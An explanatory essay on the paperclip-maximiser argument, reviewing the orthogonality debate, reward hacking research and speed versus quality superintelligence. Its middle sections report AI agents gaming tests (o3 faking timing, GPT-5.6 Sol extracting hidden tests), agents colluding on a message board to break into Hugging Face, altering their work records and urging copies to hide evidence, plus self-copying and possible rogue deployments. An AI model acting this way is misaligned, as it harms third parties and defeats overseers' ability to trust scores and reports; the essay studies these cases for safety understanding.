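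### The orthogonality thesis

The principle behind the reply is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in a 2012 paper. He held that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, almost every point on the graph represents a possible agent. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to be stupid.

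The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn that killing people is wrong and still have no motive to avoid it. But Bostrom denies that the thesis depends on Hume, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a clever mind might lack those beliefs or have other motives that were stronger.

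The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that a clever machine would probably have bad goals. A typewriter can produce any string of letters, but that tells us little about what people type. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who defend the modest claim about possibility and then argue as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that the argument for catastrophe also relies on instrumental convergence and on the assumption that relatively few possible goals are compatible with human survival.

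Heylighen claims that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He argues that because these models learn to continue text written by people, they pick up human values along with human knowledge. He may be right about how these models come to have values, but the thesis could still be true of minds made in other ways.

### One kind of intelligence, or two?

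Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say that the argument for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. They think both premises are true if interpreted charitably. But a machine would need general intelligence, the sort that people have and more of it, to escape human control, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. If the two are different, the conclusion doesn't follow.

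Müller and Cannon's best evidence is what a game-playing machine would have to do to become dangerous. An ordinary chess program has no information about anything beyond the board, however well it plays. To threaten anybody, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that its opponent is a creature it could bribe or kill. They call this widening the frame, and people do it all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A general may choose to lose a battle to win the war.

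Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. Believers in the argument accept that it could think killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but apparently not that it could think some things are more important than winning at Go. This line seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon, since a machine that can see that people are in its way could presumably also ask whether winning is worth it.

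Häggström (2021), a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gives the fullest reply in an unpublished draft, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A paperclip maximiser could think about its goal, but, as Bostrom had argued, it would judge any new goal by the old one, so it would nearly always keep its goal of making paperclips.

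Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine threatens to smash the maximiser, and every paperclip it comes across, unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the other machine will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser therefore changes its goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

He deals with the forbidden thoughts by separating the ability to consider a claim from the tendency to accept it. A superintelligence could consider any claim that people can, but its greater intelligence would make it less likely to accept false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether it is true that killing all humans has negative utility depends on what utility means. The claim is false if utility means games of Go won, but may well be true if it means pleasure minus suffering. AlphaGo+++ could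 work out the second case without having any reason to care.

This answers the objection that the argument is invalid. When the machine considers options outside the game, it finds new ways to win, but what counts as winning stays the same. A chess player who thinks of poisoning his opponent still wants the title. So the distinction between thinking of murder and giving up Go is not arbitrary, because only giving up Go requires the machine to have a different goal.

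Häggström's reply is weaker as a prediction about real machines. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. He answered that a machine which switched for that reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser. That is true by definition, so it doesn't show whether anyone could build a machine with such a stable goal, and Häggström admits some circularity. Müller and Cannon can point out that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Whether a machine would do the same probably depends on how its makers build it.

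Even if Müller and Cannon were right, AI could still be dangerous. They accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Would a better thinker have better goals?

A sufficiently clever machine might find the right answers to ethical questions, if there are any. Bostrom took this idea seriously in his 2003 paper. He wrote that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence. He suggested asking it how we would judge different outcomes if we had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. It could also work out what we meant by a request, which would make careless wording less dangerous.

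He nevertheless held that designers must choose its top goal with great care. A machine that can work out what is right, or what we meant, will use that ability for our benefit only if its goals already lead it to. If the machine has no rival, people may not get a second attempt. The remark about ethics is also conditional, because if ethics is partly a matter of what one cares about, better reasoning will not supply that part.

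Häggström argues that moral insight would save us by itself only if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but concedes that if it were true, most of his own argument would fail, because the paperclip maximiser would reason its way out of wanting paperclips.

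People might still not survive. Suppose the moral truth is that there should be as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on it would turn all available matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which is unlikely to be human brains. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse that position.

There is some evidence that intelligence improves people's morals. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung's summary of his own paper, cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. But they had grown up among other people and presumably shared ordinary human sympathies. Learning may have refined a concern for others that they already had and that a machine might lack.

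Dung (2024) concludes that a superintelligence could have bad goals. One argument he criticises relies on moral internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act to be right must be motivated to do it. Dung contends that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies. On many versions of internalism, the motivation can be weak. Someone may sincerely believe that he ought to give more to charity, feel a slight pull to do so and still keep his money. A paperclip maximiser could likewise feel a slight pull to do what it judges right and go on making paperclips.

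Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with a possible middle position on where a machine's goals would settle if they shifted as it reflected. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they could settle almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order holds, every machine's goals would end up at the one true morality. But there might be a limited number of end points, some good for people and some not. Designers would then not need to specify human values perfectly, as long as the machine started close enough to a good end point.

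### What language models change

Bostrom's 2003 paper and Bensinger's essay were written when people expected programmers to code a goal into a machine that did not yet understand ordinary language. Language models, by contrast, understood ordinary language before anyone gave them such a goal. A model asked to design a factory that makes as many paperclips as possible will discuss wire, machinery and costs. Heylighen argues that it would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training, except perhaps discussions of the paperclip maximiser, would make that a plausible continuation. He overstates his case by putting the probability at zero, but such a model can plainly predict that the proposal would horrify its user.

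So misunderstanding is no longer the likely failure, at least for everyday requests. Bensinger's timing problem has also become less severe, because developers can now tell a system in plain words to do what they mean, and it can work out what they mean well before it is powerful enough to resist correction.

A system could understand what we meant and still not want to do it. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, an essay on LessWrong, compares giving a machine a goal to sending a message from John to Mary. John may fail to ask for what he meant, or Mary may misread the message or not care. The essay describes current training as a trick that makes a text predictor seem to care about following commands. Some people object to "seem". They point out that language models usually do what users intend, rather than only predicting it, and that behaviour is evidence of motivation.

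Good behaviour is evidence of good aims, but a machine might also do as people intend because that serves some other goal for now. Greater understanding makes the two cases harder to tell apart, since the machine can work out what its testers hope to see. The early trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would catch the robot that steals paperclips from the shop, but they might not catch one that behaves well during the trials because it understands the consequences of stealing. Researchers have begun to test how far current models follow the intent of their instructions.

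Developers may not need to get a machine's motives exactly right. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they should aim for AI systems that follow instructions safely. The most important requirement is that these systems are motivated to reject opportunities to go rogue, which they could be even if their other preferences were quite strange. But if a machine had unlimited power and long-term plans of its own, a small flaw in its values might lead to disaster.

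Heylighen dismisses the paperclip scenario but worries about a more ordinary failure. A model trying to help a user who is about to lose his job might dig up incriminating material about the user's boss and suggest blackmail. Heylighen expects training to prevent failures this obvious. The model in his example understands what the user wants, and it would probably also know that blackmail is wrong.

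## Do today's AI systems pursue the letter of a goal against its intent?

Today's language models can usually identify what their users want. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually does more of whatever earned it. The reward is a proxy objective, so researchers can test what the models do when an action other than the intended one would score better. Scoring well in a way that defeats the reward's purpose is called reward hacking.

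### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, in which a system that had no information about what people wanted learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course but get no direct reward for completing it. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

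The agent pursued its proxy objective to the letter, but it had no way of knowing that it was meant to finish the race, so its behaviour isn't evidence of what a system that did know would do. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, suggested showing an agent how people play, having people judge its attempts, or training it on many similar games until it developed a kind of common sense about races. Developers have since done something like all three with language models, which learn from a vast range of human writing and then from human ratings of their answers. Reward hacking should have faded away if its only cause had been ignorance of the intended goal.

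### Models that know better

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one example, METR's researchers asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a calculation. The model found the answer that the scoring software had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that its program seemed fast.

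METR found this kind of cheating in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a larger set of general software tasks. METR attributed the difference to o3 being able to see the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3, after it had cheated, whether it had kept to what the user intended, it answered no all ten times.

That answer separates o3 from the boat. It is weaker evidence that o3 knew it was cheating during the task, since a model can recognise a cheat only later, when it reads back over its work. But o3 plainly had the knowledge it needed to avoid cheating, and it cheated anyway. Bensinger's genie, which knows what we meant and has no reason to do it, describes o3 better than Hibbard's machine, which cannot tell a smiley from a face.

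### An ability that nobody could measure

By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to ruin a measurement. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to find its 50% time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and used its success rates to work out its time horizon.

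METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

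| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how the same attempts can produce such different answers. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, fails in three and cheats in three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so its time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. Excluding the attempts with cheating leaves four successes in seven, or 57%, which also puts the horizon above 16 hours but rests on fewer attempts. In METR's real data, excluding cheating removed every attempt at several of the long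 tasks that matter most for the estimate. This is why the interval in the middle row runs to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The tasks take people a day at most, so the figure of 270 hours is an extrapolation and doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol can do nearly seven weeks of honest work. The figure of 11.3 hours may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. The scores don't show whether it cheated because it was stuck or because cheating was easier. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, METR thinks the model's abilities are not far beyond those of its rivals.

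The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate about 24-fold, which shows that the cheating substantially affected the results. It also shows that Goodhart's law applies to test scores, which researchers use as a proxy for ability.

METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate could change with either. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

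### The Hugging Face incident

In these tests the damage went no further than the score. That changed in July 2026, when several hundred AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an attempt to pass a test. (An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reacting to the results.)

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task identifies a software flaw for the agent to exploit. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another.

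Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw they named could not be used to get the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at roughly 30 to 40%. In its technical report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Agents given an impossible task looked for other ways to pass. Some noticed that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system, and others soon found the messages. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

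OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and between 8 and 13 July they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

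### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the incident as reward hacking by agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR judged instead that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

METR's account fits the order of events better. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, so they had little use for stolen flags. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also examine a record of their work and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how this check worked. OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

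Both accounts are open to doubt. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They acknowledge that the copies made errors and that they could not rule out deception. The two accounts may also describe different agents. OpenAI found that agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions, and some may have gone looking for them.

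Whichever motive came first, nobody has reported that the agent was trying to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do and behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face still had to deal with a break-in, much as the paperclip maximiser in the thought experiment harms people without bearing them ill will.

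Like many current models, the agents write out their reasoning as they work, and METR found from this text that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they expected the cheating research to be broadly useful and tended to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

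A paperclip maximiser follows its instructions too faithfully, whereas the agents in this incident disobeyed theirs. They had been told to use only the named flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Instead, they optimised literally for a passing score, based on how they imagined the scorer would award it. Literal optimisation of a reward can therefore lead a machine to disobey an explicit order, and designers who concentrate on wording their orders carefully may be guarding against the wrong mistake.

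The agents did not always put their own scores first, however. METR reports that some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would help the others learn about the scorer. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had almost used up their budgets or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One agent that still had a chance of passing prepared such an experiment, estimated its risk at more than 10%, and deleted it minutes before handing in its work. An agent that wanted only a high score for itself would never have volunteered unless it had nothing to lose. The agents seem to have had a loose mixture of aims, which included passing, helping other agents to pass and finishing what they had started.

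### Where the habit came from

OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating increased as training went on. One training task told an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated time" show a particular date and hour. The site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward for satisfying the instruction exactly, though in a way its designers would not have wanted.

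Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so each success of this kind made the next one more likely. Cooperation may have spread similarly. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through a special tool, and it believes they generalised this to any channel they could find.

Designers could in principle remove such rewards one at a time, but as with Marklund and colleagues' electricity grid, nobody can list every trick in advance. OpenAI states that it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but admits that it is hard to ensure that every problem in a large training run has an intended solution. It can also be hard to tell a cheat from a clever shortcut, since people often want machines to find shortcuts.

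### Tests built on the thought experiment

Researchers found all these cases while measuring or training something else. Two studies from 2025 were designed to look for the behaviour in the paperclip story.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared instrumental goals in models trained by direct reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, and models trained on people's ratings of their answers. The researchers expected more in the first group, because that training rewards a model for reaching a goal and may leave it free to invent the means. They built a set of tests called InstrumentalEval, and in early experiments they found cases in which a model told to make money pursued aims nobody had given it, such as copying itself.

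Instrumental convergence predicts that a model trying to earn money will copy itself, since more copies could earn more. But language models have also read many stories about machines that copy themselves, and a model may imitate those stories without working out that copying would help. Comparing o1 with other models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because the models differ in other ways. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of instrumental goals, because agents whose task was to exploit a single flaw acquired internet access, administrator rights and allies, all of which they needed for a plan of their own.

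In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could keep a quantity in balance, as a body keeps its temperature steady, or would drift into increasing it without limit, as the paperclip maximiser does. They used two small models that were already old by 2025 standards, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran each ten times on every test, with 100 steps per run. At each step the model saw the current quantities and its reward, and chose how much to consume or harvest.

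Both models largely succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target, but when they had two to manage, they often began well and then went wrong. In one run, GPT-4o mini began to increase its consumption of the second quantity by five units at a time, taking 15, then 20, then 25. Apart from a few interruptions, it continued until it was taking 325 units at step 99, and it finished nearly 11,000 units above the target. The first quantity stayed close to its target.

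In another test, the models had two things to harvest, with falling returns on each, so the best plan was to gather some of both. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its ten units fairly evenly for a few steps, then shifted towards the first objective, and from step 11 put everything into it. It finished with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second, while an even split would have given 615 of each. Ignoring falling returns was also the most damaging mistake in the 99-unit world. An explicit hint about balance improved the results considerably, though the models still failed occasionally.

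Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models fall back on maximising a single thing without limit, a habit that reinforcement learning might encourage. They also offer another explanation, that a model starts to imitate its own recent actions. This seems more likely for the run that reached 325, because 15, 20, 25 is the kind of pattern a text predictor would continue, and the model's reward fell as it moved away from the target. The boat agent circled because circling earned it reward, but GPT-4o mini got none for its thousands of surplus units, so it wasn't reward hacking and may not have been optimising anything.

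*BioBlue* also gives no overall failure rates. Some runs went well to the end, and the published tables are meant to illustrate the failures. The study shows that a model can look like a runaway maximiser without having a maximiser's goal, but it does not show how often this happens or whether newer models do it.

### Does the goal outlast the task?

Nobody has found a current model with a single final goal that it pursues in every situation, as a paperclip maximiser would. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI systems, cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of systems exploiting gaps in their goals but no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking. The paper attributes this absence to current systems not being sophisticated enough. That may be right, but we would also expect to see no clear cases if the theory behind the paperclip maximiser were wrong.

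The paper appeared in January 2026. The Hugging Face incident six months later comes closer to power-seeking than any earlier evidence. The agents deliberately took control of other people's systems, knowing they had no permission, but they seem to have sought that control only for the test. METR describes one leading agent that looked for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software it had to exploit. When its helpers found none, it appeared to lose interest, although its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

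The agents' deceptions were just as narrow. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. In the cases METR saw, they did so to fool the automatic scorer, not the people in charge. A machine with long-term plans would have had most reason to deceive those people, because they could switch it off.

The behaviour also depends heavily on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standing instructions and software that customers get, which encourage it to stay within bounds. A final goal should be harder to displace, so this result suggests that the agents had a strong habit rather than a fixed purpose. However, the result comes from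 the company whose models caused the incident, and a model that behaves well with clear instructions and close supervision may not do so without them.

Some 2026 evidence is more worrying. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This conclusion is tentative, and a minimal deployment would be far less severe than the paperclip scenario. A later investigation did not examine whether such agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

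METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, which it took as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour, such as systematic power-seeking. But the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by one copy of the model to get another to hide evidence. METR might become more concerned if future models appear to misbehave much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks tests before release cannot settle the matter without deep access to a company's internal systems.

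## How does a faster mind differ from a better one?

A machine could outthink people by having the thoughts they would have, only sooner, or by having thoughts that would never occur to them. Someone with enough time could follow every step of the faster machine's plan for making paperclips, but the better machine's plan might make no sense to anyone, however long they studied it.

### Vinge's dog

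The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the two possibilities separate names in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an article he presented at a NASA symposium. He called a mind that matches a human one but runs much faster "weak superhumanity", and argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up, using one that runs a million times faster as his example. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what it would be like, so he asked readers to imagine speeding up a dog's mind enormously, and whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would "add up to any human insight".

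Even with a faster mind, a dog would presumably learn a great deal about its neighbourhood but nothing about algebra. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence described only the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong kind.

Even if a faster dog would achieve little, a faster person might achieve a lot, because people write down what they learn and build on it. In the last thousand years they went from the abacus to quantum mechanics with much the same brains as their ancestors. But that took billions of people, with new ones born in each generation, and Vinge doubted that a single mind could keep making progress in this way. He wrote that after a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At a million times human speed, those years would pass in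 a day or two of outside time. Elsewhere in the article, he gives the fast mind a few weeks of outside time before it burns out.

### Two explosions

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated two runaway processes that people often combine. Chalmers, a philosopher, took the "intelligence explosion" from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself, which could do the same in turn. The "speed explosion" comes from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that human-level machines take over the work of designing them. Once the designers run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

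2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

however many doublings there are.

Chalmers points out that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other, but that they work well together. In his example, a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent.

| Generation | Years since the start | Speed | Intelligence |
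|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 8 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 32 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 1,024 | 2.59 |

In this example, nearly all the acceleration comes from speed. If speed stayed fixed, every generation would take two years and the tenth would arrive after 20 years. If only speed improved, the tenth would still arrive just before the end of the fourth year, but it would be the original mind running 1,024 times faster.

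Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process somewhere, though probably far above the human level. The assumption of steady doubling is also weaker than it once was. Clock rate, the number of ticks per second by which a processor times its steps, has risen much more slowly than it used to. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* gives the record base rate for a production processor as 5.5 billion ticks a second, set in 2012. Chips have improved since then mainly in other ways, such as doing more things at once.

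Chalmers also stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. He reserves "superintelligence" for a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. By that standard, Bostrom's speed superintelligence would not be a superintelligence.

### Fast thinking and fast takeoff

How fast a mind thinks is separate from how fast takeoff happens, though the two are easy to confuse. Takeoff is AI's passage from human level to far beyond it, which might take days or decades. Chalmers thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the last stage and "within decades" a conservative one, and noted that some people would say days.

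A fast mind could take decades to develop. Engineers might begin with a brain emulation that runs at a tenth of human speed and spend 50 years making it a thousand times faster. A machine that thinks no faster than a person could also have a sudden takeoff, if one software change made it far better at reasoning overnight.

The two are connected, though, because AI systems can work on AI. *Superintelligence 6*, notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, sets out his argument about takeoff, which starts from a definition:

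growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If machines do the research and think 100 times faster, optimisation power may grow by up to 100 times. If improvements also become 100 times harder to find, the system improves no faster than before. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to stay constant or fall around human-level intelligence, and concluded that machines might start to drive most of their own improvement within minutes to years of reaching that level. The writer of the notes doubts this argument.

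A comment on *Superintelligence 6* describes another connection between speed and quality. If a machine already has enormous speed and memory when the quality of its thinking reaches human level, it will be a speed superintelligence immediately, without first being an ordinary human-level mind.

### What a speed-up factor means

Bostrom gives the best-known illustrations of speed, in a passage the blogger Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. An emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A four-hour afternoon would give it about four and a half years of thinking time. At a factor of a million, Bostrom writes, the emulation could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours at that speed would give it about 913 years of continuous thought, which equals about 4,000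 years of a scholar's career at 2,000 hours a year.

He also imagines a friend dropping a teacup while your mind runs 10,000 times faster than normal. You would see the cup fall towards the carpet over several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is a slight exaggeration, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like 75 minutes at that speed.

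The outside world would seem very slow to a faster mind. *Superintelligence 5*, the same reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the forms of superintelligence, mentions that the mind might cope by having a very small body or living in a virtual world.

### Why clock speed is not thinking speed

A millionfold speedup sounds plausible partly because electronic parts are so fast. According to the summary, Bostrom says that digital minds could have components ten million times faster than neurons, and that signals could travel between them about two million times faster. But a machine built from such parts would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person.

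*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from 2024, explains why this doesn't follow. Connections between neurons typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second. But one tick does very little. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. The basic operation of a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers, and doing this efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, or 100,000 ticks.

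A typical model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and each layer must wait for the one before. One pass through the model therefore takes at least

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

Each pass produces one token, a word or part of a word, and the model can write about 50 tokens a second. That is roughly 20 times the speed of a quick human typist, by the essay's estimate, although the machine's parts are ten million times faster than the brain's.

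By other measures, the brain is faster. The essay cites an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A language model of the time needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² calculations for each token, so a computer with the brain's capacity could have produced 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, agrees that brains compute faster than machines but adds that they communicate far more slowly. People exchange a few bits of information a second, while machines exchange billions, so people never share most of what they work out.

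An engineer who works on AI chips replied to the 2024 essay that it describes today's shared, general-purpose hardware, not what is possible. He calculated that a model could run a million times faster than a brain if each of its connections had its own circuit. Such a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one leading chip of the time. The essay's writer answered that signals cannot travel faster than light, so a single chip covering two square kilometres could run at only about 300,000 clock cycles a second. The engineer said he would use thousands of separate chips with optical links. But he saw no point in building it yet, because a model of that time would go badly wrong within a few minutes, and extra speed would only make that happen sooner.

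Both could be right, since one measured existing machines and the other estimated a limit. But neither clock rate nor tokens per second measures a mind's speed-up factor. A model may need a thousand tokens to work out something a person sees at a glance, or cover in one sentence what takes a person an hour. A fairer test is to give a person and a machine the same task, require equally good work, and divide the person's time by the machine's. The result will vary from task to task. A computer multiplies large numbers billions of times faster than a person, but this doesn't show that it thinks fast in general.

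### Faster, more or better

Bostrom's book adds a third form to Vinge's two, a collective superintelligence made up of many smaller minds working together. People can improve it by adding minds or organising them better. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom had declined to count the scientific community as a single intellect. *Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms to bakers, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

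Adding more minds is usually a poor substitute for making one mind faster. If you want to find one fact on the internet, thinking ten times faster gets you the answer in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one. A group has to divide the task into parts that its members can do at the same time, and then tell one another what they found. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a single mind, if fast enough, could match almost anything a group can do. The exception might be a group with varied knowledge and approaches, though one mind could also try different approaches in turn.

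Science may be an example of how badly groups scale. One member of the reading group compared lists of significant advances and estimated that the number of advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. He blamed limited attention, since scientists can read only so many papers and adding researchers to a field mostly adds papers that nobody reads. Others thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments in his field were simple enough for many people to do, and that each of his own had been much harder than the last.

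How the three forms compare depends on which explanation is correct. If attention is the limit, a single very fast mind would overcome it, because it could read everything. If the remaining discoveries are harder, a fast mind would face the same difficulty, but a better one might not.

### What each form could eventually do

Bostrom distinguishes between a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, and its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do by first building another kind of mind. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, but he argues that their indirect reach is the same because each could create the others. A speed superintelligence could spend centuries of its own time on AI research and design a better thinker. A quality superintelligence could design faster computers, or make copies of itself and organise them.

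Suppose two minds each have to sort a list of n items. The faster mind thinks 1,000 times as fast but compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps. The better mind uses a method that takes about n × log₂ n steps. With 1,000 items, the faster mind finishes about ten times sooner. With about 14,000 items they take the same time, and with a million the better mind finishes about 50 times sooner. On large enough problems, a better method beats any fixed advantage in speed. But the faster mind could also stop sorting and look for a better method, with 1,000 years of thought available every year. Human programmers found the better sorting method within a few years of building the first computers.

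Bostrom's claim that a faster mind could build a better one can hold only for minds already good enough to do the research. A dog's mind, sped up as Vinge imagined, would never manage it. The claim also assumes that the mind would choose to build a successor. A paperclip maximiser that was merely fast would build a better mind only if it trusted the new machine to share its goal of making paperclips.

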